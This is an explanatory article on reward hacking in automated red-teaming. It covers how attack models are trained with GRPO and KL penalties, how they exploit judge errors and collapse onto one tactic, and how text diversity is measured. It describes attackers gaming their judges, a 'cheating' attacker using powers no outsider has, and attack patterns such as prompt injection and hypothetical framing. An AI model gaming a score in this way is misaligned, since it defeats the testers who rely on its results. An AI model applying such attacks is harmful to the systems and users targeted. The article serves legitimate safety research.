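# Reward hacking in automated red-teaming: when attack models optimise a proxy instead of harm

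## How a model is trained to attack another model

In automated red-teaming, one language model writes attacks to test another. Testers train the attack model by trial and error. It writes a prompt meant to draw out harmful or forbidden behaviour, a program scores the target's reply, and training makes prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score is a proxy for what the testers want, which is a varied set of attacks that produce real failures. Reward hacking occurs when the attack model raises the score in ways that don't reveal such failures.

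*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces red-teaming to Cold War simulations of the 1960s, in which the US military tried to anticipate Soviet threats. For AI, *STAR* (2024) adopts the definition of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Under that definition, red-teamers test an AI system methodically to find out whether it has dangerous abilities, produces harmful output or poses a threat through its infrastructure.

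At first people did the probing by hand. Anthropic published 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) argued for automation because manual work is expensive, which limits how many attacks testers collect and how varied they are. They cited Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that hostile users provoked into sending racist tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but missed that one. Developers now also want attacks as training material, and OpenAI says in *GPT‑Red* (2026), the announcement of an attack model described below, that human exercises cannot supply the volume and diversity such training needs. Human testing continues, and in *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024), OpenAI described using manual, automated and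 mixed methods side by side.

### Once round the loop

An attacker writes a prompt, a target (often called the "defender") answers it, and a judge decides whether the answer is harmful. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) calls the prompt p, the target M and the judge R. The target returns a response y = M(p), and the judge scores that response, taking the prompt into account. Reinforcement learning adds a step that uses the score to update the attacker.

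Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained one small open model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen, to attack another, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The attacker received a description of one forbidden behaviour from a public list and a statement that this was an authorised safety evaluation, but no examples of strategies. It wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 behaviours, 1,536 in all, and the target answered every one. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark then judged each result yes or no. The reward was 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and it depended on nothing else. After one round of training, the updated attacker wrote the next 1,536 attacks. Each run had 24 of these cycles, and the target was also trained after every second one.

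The usual measure of an attacker's performance is its attack success rate (ASR), which can mean either the share of attacks or the share of harmful requests attacked that the judge counts as successful. These are different quantities. Tava reports ASR@1, the share of behaviours on which the first attack works, separately from ASR@8, the share on which at least one of eight works. If every attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, ASR@1 would be 10% and ASR@8 would be 57%. Conventions can differ even for a single system. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) defines ASR as the share of test cases with at least one success, while one of the charts in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red averages over all attempts. Comparing two ASR figures means little unless the number of attempts, the counting rule and the judge are the same.

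### From verdicts to learning

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word. In reinforcement learning, these probabilities make up the model's policy. Trainers usually cannot calculate how a small change to the attacker's weights would change the judge's verdict, because the weights affect the verdict only through sampled text and another model whose internals the trainers may not have. Policy-gradient methods avoid this calculation by sampling some attacks, scoring them, and then raising the probability of the tokens in attacks that did better than expected and lowering it for those that did worse.

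Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older standard method, predicts the expected reward by training an additional network that is often about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs fewer computing resources, to train models on mathematics problems. GRPO takes several attempts at the same prompt and uses their average reward as the expected reward. According to *PIPETTE* (2026), the leading reinforcement-learning attackers for prompt injection, an important class of attack, now use GRPO.

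For each attack in a group, GRPO computes an advantage:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

Here r is the attack's own reward, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the whole group. Suppose the attacker writes eight attacks for one goal and two succeed. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each success therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the exact figures depend on how the software computes the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54.

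*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the standard deviation of yes-or-no rewards as √(k(G − k)) / G, where k is the number of successes among G attempts. The advantages for a group of eight follow from this formula.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
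| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt on a prompt succeeds, it receives the largest advantage. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly every attempt had the same result. If the target refuses almost everything and the judge mistakenly marks a single failed attempt as a success, that attempt receives the same maximum advantage as a real success.

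GRPO in this form also gives every token in an attack the same advantage, so the update doesn't distinguish between the phrase that produced the reward and the pleasantries around it. If a useless opening appears in several high-scoring attacks, it becomes more likely along with the rest.

In the first and last rows of the table, the attacker learns nothing from the group. If all eight attacks fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, which leaves the formula undefined. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, set the advantage to zero in that case, and Tava gets the same result by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups and samples more until the batch holds only mixed ones. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that in a uniform group,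 only the penalty described in the next part still affects training. Uniform groups are common. In Tava's runs, only 39% of groups carried any signal early in training, when few attacks worked, and 89% did by the end. Because only the verdicts count, eight near-copies that all succeed get the same zero advantage as eight different ideas that all succeed.

The method also limits how much the attacker gains from a large change in one update. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), a follow-up to the first study, describes this rule, called "clipping". The training program compares each token's current probability with its probability at the start of the update. Once a token in a successful attack has become more than 1.2 times as likely, the objective stops rewarding further increases. For a token in a failed attack, it stops rewarding further decreases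 once the probability falls below 0.8 times its starting value. The attacker can still change a lot over many updates because the limit applies to each update separately.

### The pull back to the starting model

A separate term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, counteracts that longer drift by penalising the attacker for moving away from the model it started as. KL divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For each token, the usual estimate is e^δ − δ − 1, where δ is the logarithm of the ratio of the starting model's probability to the current one. The estimate is zero when the two probabilities are equal and about 1.4 when the attacker has made a token ten times as likely as before. A weight, β, sets the strength of the penalty relative to the reward.

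*DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, while Tava's attackers trained with 0.005. If a token has become more likely than it was at the start, the smaller penalty pushes its log-probability down with a strength of at most 0.005, however far it has risen. A successful attack with an advantage of 1.73 pushes it up with a strength of 1.73 at the beginning of an update. Failed attacks that contain the same token cancel part of that upward push, which narrows the gap, but a penalty this small will not stop a pattern that keeps succeeding from becoming more likely.

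Perez and colleagues had already measured what happens as the penalty weakens. They used DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher model both as the attacker and as the basis for the target chatbot, and a smaller classifier labelled each reply as offensive or not. They first prompted the attacker for questions without training it, and half a million questions drew 18,444 offensive replies (3.7%). They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked, and trained the result by reinforcement learning (with an earlier algorithm than GRPO) at three strengths of KL penalty. Their penalty weight is a share of the total loss, so its values cannot be compared directly with β. Self-BLEU, in the last column, measures how similar the questions are in wording, with higher values meaning more similar.

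| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting alone | 3.7% | 42.3 |
| Fine-tuning on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 |

At 0.4, the trained attacker looks much like the human adversaries on both measures. A modest loosening to 0.3 doubles the success rate and raises the overlap in wording by more than half. At that setting, 78% of the questions contain the word "invisible", because the attacker had settled on asking the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it. Judging by the classifier's scores, this is a real weakness of the chatbot, but it is also close to a single finding repeated thousands of times.

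Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, drew the opposite practical lesson and removed the penalty to get the strongest attack they could. In their tests, even a penalty weight of 0.01 noticeably lowered the attacker's reward, while a weight of zero brought it close to the maximum. The prompts stayed readable, probably because the attacker began as a fluent language model. But the attacker often converged on one universal pattern, a fixed wrapper around any goal, and Wen and colleagues remark that the template could then be used without the model.

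I would not read the two results as a disagreement about the facts.

The penalty slows the attack model's movement towards any high-scoring pattern, whether that pattern exploits a flaw in the target or a quirk of the judge. A strong penalty therefore suppresses some real attacks along with the spurious ones, and a weak one allows both.

### From 2022 to GPT-Red

Later work kept the loop of Perez and colleagues but changed its parts. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024), the researchers asked people to compete with their automated attacker, and no participant got a reply that the toxicity classifier rated above 0.5. The same classifier gave 0.99 to a polite reply about whether cats can be friends with humans, so this result is weaker evidence for the strength of automation than the researchers took it to be. Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the job into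 two steps. The first generates many different goals, each with its own success test, and in the second a trained attacker pursues them. By 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft were using GRPO to alternately train the attacker and the target, so that each had to adapt to the other.

GPT-Red, which OpenAI announced in July 2026, is the current example of an attack model trained at large scale. It mainly performs prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an AI agent will read while working for someone else. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of its recent production models. They describe the work as the largest published safety training run.

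This version keeps the basic loop but adds several steps. Each time, the training system picks a task, a target and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text, and gives the attacker a goal. The attacker can try drafts on the target and revise them before submitting a final version. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules. The target then continues its task from the point of insertion, and the system uses the outcome to train both models. The attacker is rewarded when a valid attack makes the target fail. In OpenAI's tests, it succeeded in far more scenarios than human red-teamers did.

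### Two uses for the attacks

Developers use the attacks this process produces to measure how safe a model is and to train it to resist such attacks. A flawed score causes different problems for each use. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for both.

Flaws in the judge or the attacker can distort measurements of the target's safety. The target looks worse than it is when the judge flags harmless replies, and better when the judge misses harmful ones. An attacker that knows only one trick can produce a reassuringly low attack success rate against a target that resists that trick but has other weaknesses. Some of these errors can be corrected. Perez and colleagues advised using a classifier with many false positives only to nominate candidates for people or other classifiers to check. They considered false negatives worse, because failures that the classifier misses are never checked.

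In Tava's set-up, each attack that the judge counts as successful becomes a pair of answers, the target's own reply and a short refusal, and training teaches the target to prefer the refusal. If the judge was wrong and the reply was harmless, this trains the target to refuse harmless requests. Tava mixes in ordinary questions with helpful answers to counter this. A narrow attacker causes a different problem, because the target gets thousands of training examples of one trick and few or none of the others.

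Training and evaluation can also miss the same types of attack when both use attacks from one model. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for evaluation. This is a demanding test of whether resistance carries over to harder attacks, but both halves lack any type of attack that GPT-Red never tries. They also evaluated the model on attacks from a human red-teaming competition, which do not depend on what GPT-Red learned to write.

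## What counts as reward hacking in an attack model

Testers train an attack model to exploit flaws in a target model, so it is reward hacking when it exploits flaws in the judge instead. A prompt can earn a reward either by making the target misbehave or by drawing out a harmless reply that the judge mistakes for misbehaviour, and training reinforces both. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) lists dependence on imperfect judges as a fundamental challenge for its method, in which the attacker works over several turns of conversation.

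Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find flaws in a scorer, using the same kind of reinforcement learning that red-teamers use against targets (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*). Even with this model, they could not treat every high-scoring output as an exploit, because some were good answers.

### When a higher score can mean a worse attacker

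Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the term its first formal definition. It compares policies, the ways of behaving that a model could learn, by the reward each would earn on average. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

proxy(π′) > proxy(π) and true(π′) < true(π)

A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that moving from π to π′ raises the proxy's expected value but lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable.

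Their example is a robot that should clean three rooms, each worth one point. If its owner rewards it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true count. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, though it is worth less. In this example, leaving rooms out of the proxy is safe only if the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room included.

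The robot either cleans a room or does not, but a language model samples its output, which makes a conflict much harder to avoid. For example, an attacker might be able to write three kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt does | Judge's score | Real failures |
|---|---|---|
| The target refuses | 0 | 0 |
| The target misbehaves | 1 | 1 |
| The target gives a harmless reply that the judge flags | 1 | 0 |

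This judge is hackable because attackers can mix different kinds of prompt. If half of an attacker's prompts make the target misbehave and the target refuses the rest, the judge's average score and the real failure rate are both 0.5. If 60% of the attacker's prompts instead draw out the harmless reply and the target refuses the rest, the judge's average rises to 0.6 while the real failure rate falls to 0. The judge would be unhackable if every attacker had to use only one kind of prompt, since no kind gets a higher score from the judge than another while causing fewer real failures.

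Skalse and colleagues prove that nearly every proxy has this problem. When a model can vary its probabilities freely, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The simplest version of the proof mixes the best policy with the worst. As the share of the best policy rises from 0 to 1, the mixture's score rises from lowest to highest on both rewards. Any other policy therefore matches the score of one mixture on the proxy and of one mixture on the true reward. If those are different mixtures, a mixture halfway between them scores higher than the policy on one reward and lower on the other, so the proxy is hackable. If they are always the same mixture, the two rewards rank every policy identically.

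This standard is very strict. Training may never come near the pair of policies that violates it, and Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that hackability also doesn't show whether the trained policy is good or bad.

### Proxies that work until training begins

In practice, people choose a proxy because it has tracked the goal so far. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what training does to that relationship. Human ratings cost too much to collect in the numbers they needed, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate its preferences, and then trained a language model to score well with the imitations. The score from the imitation kept rising,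 while the score from the original rose, peaked and fell. With reinforcement learning, the original's score followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. In this formula, the score peaks at log d = α/β − 1 and returns to its starting value at log d = α/β, where d is about 2.7 times as large. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the score peaked at a larger d.

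*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimisation as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true one. Gao and colleagues expect that the true reward fell mainly because the language model drifted towards outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. Simple noise in the scores would not explain the fall, because in the noise model they analyse, some of the optimisation selects for lucky scores but the true score still rises.

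*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) turns this pattern into a definition. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the model before training. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. This excludes rewards that never had anything to do with the goal, as well as policies that still match or beat the base policy. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes as long as cars drive the way people do. Autonomous cars optimised for speed blocked motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars behind them never arrived. In a language-model test with a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, the true reward fell from 16.37 to 9.16 when nothing kept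 the model near its starting point.

An attack model can easily outperform its base policy. Suppose the base policy, an untrained attacker, writes 100 prompts and the judge counts five successes, four of them real. After training, the judge counts 60 successes, ten of them real. The attacker now has more real successes, so it is not reward hacking by the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, even though 50 of its 60 successes are false.

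*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) allows for reward hacking that raises the proxy but leaves quality unchanged. In one example, a revised prompt raised a system's pass rate with a judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. This broader usage suits red-teaming better. Reward hacking then means raising the proxy in ways that do not advance the goal, whether or not the goal suffers. Overoptimisation is the case in which the goal does suffer.

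### Three substitutions

A definition of reward hacking needs a goal that is separate from the score. Beutel and colleagues set out to find attacks that are diverse and effective "as judged by" their judge model. Taken literally, that makes the judge part of the goal, so none of its mistakes could count as reward hacking. The score relies on three proxies for what testers care about, any of which can fail on its own. It uses differences in wording as a proxy for differences in strategy, the judge's verdict for harmful content, and harmful content for actual harm.

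*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence on wording and on verdicts. The team, from the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, trained an attacker against guardrails, the filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs. Their system removed near-duplicate attacks before each update, but they acknowledge that one successful tactic could still crowd out the others. Every attack might then earn a correct verdict and cause real harm, but all of them would use the same tactic.

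The researchers' judge also counted the wrong outcomes as successes. In their hypothetical example, an attack is meant to extract a cake recipe. The target gives out somebody's email address and phone number but no recipe, and the judge records a success. One of the researchers confirmed 274 real cases in which the judge credited an attack that had not achieved its objective. The team had used the judge's own explanations to search for suspicious cases, so the figure doesn't measure how often such errors happen.

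A detector can correctly judge an attack successful even when the attack is far from causing harm. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) rewarded some of their attack models using detectors from garak, an open-source tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities. One detector looks for image links built to leak personal data. A successful attack produced an email with such a link, but with a placeholder instead of the victim's home address, because the target model had no address to leak. They make a similar point about malware, which does no damage until somebody runs it.

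### What reward hacking is not

An attacker can narrow to a single idea without hacking its reward. Wallace and colleagues found that attackers trained against only one defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. If the check for success is accurate, every attack it counts as a success exposes a real failure in the target, but the reward doesn't measure variety. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, this omission can still make the reward hackable, since a narrower attacker may succeed more often. Diversity collapse is worth treating separately, though, because a better judge would not fix it. The attacker does hack its reward if testers add a diversity score and it raises that score by rewording the same idea.

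Judge error alone is not reward hacking either. Liu and colleagues caution that a judge's mistake does not necessarily show that the attacker learned to exploit it. Suppose a judge wrongly passes one failed attack in ten, at random. An attacker whose true success rate is t will score 0.1 + 0.9t on average. This score is too high, but the attacker can raise its expected score only by raising t. Errors become exploitable when they are more common under conditions the attacker can bring about, such as a particular topic or tone in the target's replies.

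Wahi suggests comparing the gap between proxy and true reward before and after training, to separate the initial error from the error that training amplified. In the example of the attacker whose successes went from five to 60, the gap grows from one false success per 100 attacks to 50, and the judge's original error rate accounts for very little of the final gap.

An attack model that overfits to one target also finds real failures. When Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker but not the defender, the attacker did well against that defender but worse against others. Gao and colleagues remark that overfitting can be seen as a special case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In this case, success on the training examples is a proxy for success in general. Whether to call it reward hacking therefore depends on what the testers wanted. An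 attack that works on only one model is still useful to a company about to release that model.

An attack can look odd and still be a real exploit. In one task set by Liu and colleagues, the attacker has to get a given piece of personal information past a detector. Writing the information in unusual characters that a person can still read is a genuine evasion. Leaving it out would also avoid detection, but would clearly be reward hacking if it earned a reward, which their system withholds. A check for missing information can also reject genuine evasions. One verifier, which converted each attack to an image and read the text back, wrongly rejected 19% of the attacks that contained the information.

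### Hard cases

Whether an attack counts as reward hacking depends on the reward as well as the attack's text. Suppose an attack model rewords an attack that already works. The target fails again, but the testers learn almost nothing. If the reward measures only success, the reworded attack has earned its score legitimately. If the reward also includes a diversity bonus and the new wording earns it, the model has hacked that part of the reward, because only the wording changed.

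Prompts that already contain the harmful text are harder to classify. In training GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues reject jailbreaks that supply disallowed content and ask only for a superficial change, such as a translation, because the user learns nothing materially new. This makes sense for dangerous instructions, even though the reply may look harmful to a judge.

Other outputs, such as terminal control codes, can do damage no matter who wrote them. These codes can interfere with a user's screen or leak data, and Padmakumar and colleagues trained attackers to elicit them. One successful attack closely followed an example in the attacker's instructions. It asked the target to print a string that already contained a code, and the target printed it. Because a copied code still takes effect when it reaches a terminal, a target that repeats such codes on request may have a real weakness. This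 code only changed the background colour of some text, so the attack was a poor find, but it earned the same reward as one that produced a dangerous code. Padmakumar and colleagues report more reward hacking in these experiments, each with one goal and one detector, than when they trained on many goals with a language model as judge. They give examples to support this but no rates.

An attack can also succeed because the attacker had powers that no outsider would have. For instance, it might alter the format of the target's search tool, when a real adversary could control only the text of one web page. Wallace and colleagues call this cheating and give no reward to attacks that their checks catch. The target does fail in these cases, and a judge that reports the failure is correct. The flaw is in the simulation, which the testers built to stand in for a real attack, so it should be grouped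 with flaws in the scorer.

They also reject jailbreaks that do not resemble plausible user conversations. That rule is harder to justify in the same way, since a real adversary does not have to write plausibly. It probably removes many tricks that work only on the judge, but also some real exploits that look odd.

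## Why attackers repeat themselves and how text diversity is measured

An attacker that earns reward only for success has no reason to keep a second idea once another works better. Suppose it uses attack pattern i with probability pᵢ, and that pattern succeeds at a rate sᵢ. Its expected reward is

p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₙsₙ

An attacker's average success rate is weighted by how often it uses each attack pattern, so it cannot exceed the rate of the best pattern, and it reaches that rate only when the attacker drops every weaker one. If one pattern works 60% of the time and another 50%, each use of the second instead of the first lowers the expected number of successes by 0.1. If both work 60% of the time, every mixture of the two has the same average, so the reward does nothing to preserve variety.

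A simplified model shows how quickly an attacker can come to rely on a slightly better pattern. Each update multiplies a pattern's probability by its success rate, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. An attacker that starts with an even split between the 60% and 50% patterns uses the better one 55% of the time after one update. The ratio between the two probabilities grows by a factor of 1.2 with each update, so after 24 updates it is about 80 to 1. The attacker then uses the better pattern 99% of the time, even though the weaker one would still work half the time.

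Repetition reduces coverage. A tester who collects 1,000 attacks from the attacker in the example gets about 988 of one kind and 12 of the other. Repetition may also weaken the target's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw their attackers converge on a narrow set of framings, and suspect that this is why the targets trained alongside them did poorly against unfamiliar jailbreaks. On the HarmBench benchmark, attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against both their best target and a target from a rival method, AdvGame. On a collection of "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks, attacks succeeded 24.0% of the time against their target and 10.3% against AdvGame's. These results are consistent with their suspicion but don't test it, since the two methods also use different training algorithms.

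They tried two existing remedies that adjust the randomness of the attacker's token choices. One raised diversity slightly but was hard to tune. The other kept the randomness steady but left the dominant strategy in place, which makes sense because an attacker can vary its wording a great deal without changing its strategy.

### How much the attacks narrowed

Tava set out to reproduce this collapse and measure it, using the Qwen attacker and success-only reward described earlier. After each of 24 updates, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 behaviours that it did not train on. An encoder, a model that turns a text into a vector, represented each attack. For each behaviour b, Tava took the average distance d between all pairs of attacks, and compared the trained attacker with the untrained one:

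spread retained = Σ d_b(trained) / Σ d_b(untrained)

A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before training. Tava decided in advance to count a run as narrowed only if this value and its whole 95% confidence interval fell below 0.75 while the attacker remained effective. Among other conditions, the success rate of the attacker's first attempts had to rise by at least ten percentage points. Tava measured success against the original target, so the target's training could not affect this measure.

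| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread retained after 8 updates | 1.08 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| After 16 updates | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| After 24 updates | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| After 24 updates, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 24 updates | 85% | 58% | 77% |

All three runs first met the criterion after 24 updates. Success rose by 81, 58 and 77 percentage points, while the spread fell by nearly 40%. But early in training, the spread rose to 1.41 times its starting value in run 1 (after the first update) and 1.66 times in run 2 (after the second). A tester who measured the spread only at those points would have concluded that training made the attacker more varied.

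Some of the decline comes from attacks getting longer. By the end, attacks in runs 1 and 3 were about twice as long as at the start, and the encoder places longer attacks closer together even before training. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the losses shrank to around 30%. Every confidence interval then extended above 0.75, so no run would have met the criterion on that measure, though all the intervals stayed below 1. Tava chose to stop after seeing every run's interval fall below the threshold, which makes the final intervals look more certain than they are.

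The spread is itself a proxy, since it measures how far apart one encoder places the texts. Nobody labelled the strategies by hand, but Tava used the same encoder to sort successful attacks into seven broad families. In run 1, 79% of the last batch used hypothetical framing, which presents the request as fiction or a thought experiment. In run 3, the last batch was split among four families, none with more than 32%, yet the two runs lost the same amount of spread. An attacker can apparently lose spread by repeating itself within several families as well as by settling on one.

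### Where the narrowing starts

A target that learns to resist old attacks leaves fewer that work, which could make the attacker narrow, but in a follow-up, Tava found that the attacker narrowed even when the target never changed. The follow-up compared this fixed target with normal training and with half the attacker's learning rate. After 12 updates, the attacker had kept 0.50 of its spread against the fixed target, 0.89 with normal training and 1.00 at the lower learning rate. After 24 updates, the values were 0.52, 0.55 and 0.71. Training the target therefore seems to have delayed the narrowing.

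The records suggest that the repetition comes instead from how the judge's verdicts shape the next attacks. Across all 72 updates in the three original runs, the successful attacks were more similar to one another than the full set of attacks on the same behaviours was. This was true from the first update, so training on success favoured a tighter cluster from the start. In the follow-up, a new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous batch had succeeded.

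By the end of the run with normal training, 83% to 88% of the attacks in each batch began with the same four words. Over the last six updates, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time, and the rest 52%. As in the simplified model, an option with a modest advantage became almost completely dominant, and the attacker mostly stopped using others that still worked about half the time.

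This evidence is only suggestive. Each condition had one run, and chance differences between runs were large. The first two conditions had identical settings until the target's first update, but their retained spread already differed by 0.16 by then. Tava did not test whether changing the reward would stop the narrowing, or measure whether an update made a particular successful attack more likely.

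The winning attacks may have found a real weakness in the target, or the judge may have been too ready to count replies to them as harmful. In the second case, some of the narrowing would be reward hacking. Nobody can tell which happened without a human check of the verdicts.

A second measure of the same attacks showed no narrowing. Tava compared the three-word sequences in each pair of attacks, and the average distance stayed within 4% of its starting value while the embedding distance roughly halved. A shared template can have very little effect on a measure of wording. For example, two 60-word attacks that share only a four-word opening have two three-word sequences in common out of 114, which gives a distance of 0.98 out of 1.

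### The usual scores

Most diversity scores begin with a measure of similarity between two texts. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, give a general recipe: average the similarity over all pairs in a set and reverse the sign. For N texts,

diversity = −[2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ sim(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

**Self-BLEU** uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. It treats each text in a set as the translation and the other texts as references, then averages the results:

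BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Self-BLEU = (1/N) × Σ BLEU(xᵢ, all the other texts)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-word sequences that also occur in the references, and B is a penalty for texts shorter than the references.

**BERTScore** compares words by meaning in context. A language model gives each token a vector, and the score matches every token with the most similar one in the other text. P is the average similarity of these best matches for the tokens of the first text, R is the same average for the second, and

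BERTScore = 2PR / (P + R)

**Cosine similarity of embeddings** gives each text a single vector. For texts with vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Tava's distance is 1 minus this value.

**Language-model ratings** are diversity scores that a model assigns, instead of scores calculated with a formula. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation*, Zhang, Peng and Bollegala (2025) asked GPT-4o to rate sets of sentences from 1 (highly redundant) to 5 (covering a wide range of aspects), and averaged five ratings for each set. They had first asked the model which of two sets was more diverse, but it chose the second set 87% of the time, even when they shuffled the order.

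Word matching can go badly wrong, as a harmless request shows. The table compares "Please unlock my front door" with two other texts, treating capital and small letters as different. The last column gives a BLEU score that uses only single words and word pairs.

| Second text | Shared words | Shared word pairs | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| please Unlock my Front Door | 1 of 5 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
| Please lock my front door | 4 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 0.63 |

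The same request with different capitals counts as completely different, while the opposite request counts as fairly similar. Converting the text to lowercase first would raise the score in the first row to 1, but would not help with synonyms.

### Do the scores agree with people?

Tevet and Berant asked crowdworkers to write five responses to a prompt with content as varied as possible, and then to choose one response and rephrase it five times. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher than the second. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure's score and the kind of set, varied or rephrased. Even perfect separation would give a correlation of only about 0.87, because there are two kinds of set.

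| Measure | Story endings | Replies in a dialogue | Completions of three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of distinct word sequences | 0.57 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Cosine similarity of embeddings | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Human ratings | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.78 |

Measures based on embeddings came closest to human ratings of diversity, and those based on word sequences did worst overall. The ranking changed when Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are. Word-sequence measures then tracked temperature better than human ratings did. Tevet and Berant concluded that temperature mostly changes a text's form rather than its content.

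They did not test Self-BLEU, but *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (2019) did. Its correlation with human ratings of diversity was −0.15 for sequences of up to two words and −0.08 for up to four. The correlation should be negative, since a high Self-BLEU means low diversity, but it is very weak. In *Semantic Diversity in Dialogue with Natural Language Inference* (2022), an entailment-based measure, which checks whether replies imply or contradict one another, had a much stronger correlation of 0.64 on Tevet and Berant's data.

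Zhang and colleagues tested 12 diversity measures against GPT-4o's ratings, which matched human annotators' choices 80.6% of the time. On their main dataset, Self-BLEU agreed with GPT-4o about which of two sets was more diverse in 48% to 53% of pairs, which is about chance level. Embedding-based measures agreed in 72% to 81%. Self-BLEU did better on sentences that made sense. On those written by GPT-4-turbo, its three-word version agreed with GPT-4o 73.5% of the time, compared with 27.6% when the sentences were nonsensical or scrambled. Shuffling the words of every sentence raised the Self-BLEU diversity score from 80 to 97 out of 100.

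Shuffling words barely changed the diversity score based on the cosine similarity of embeddings, but grammatical nonsense still raised it from 27 to 42. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody should measure diversity without also considering quality.

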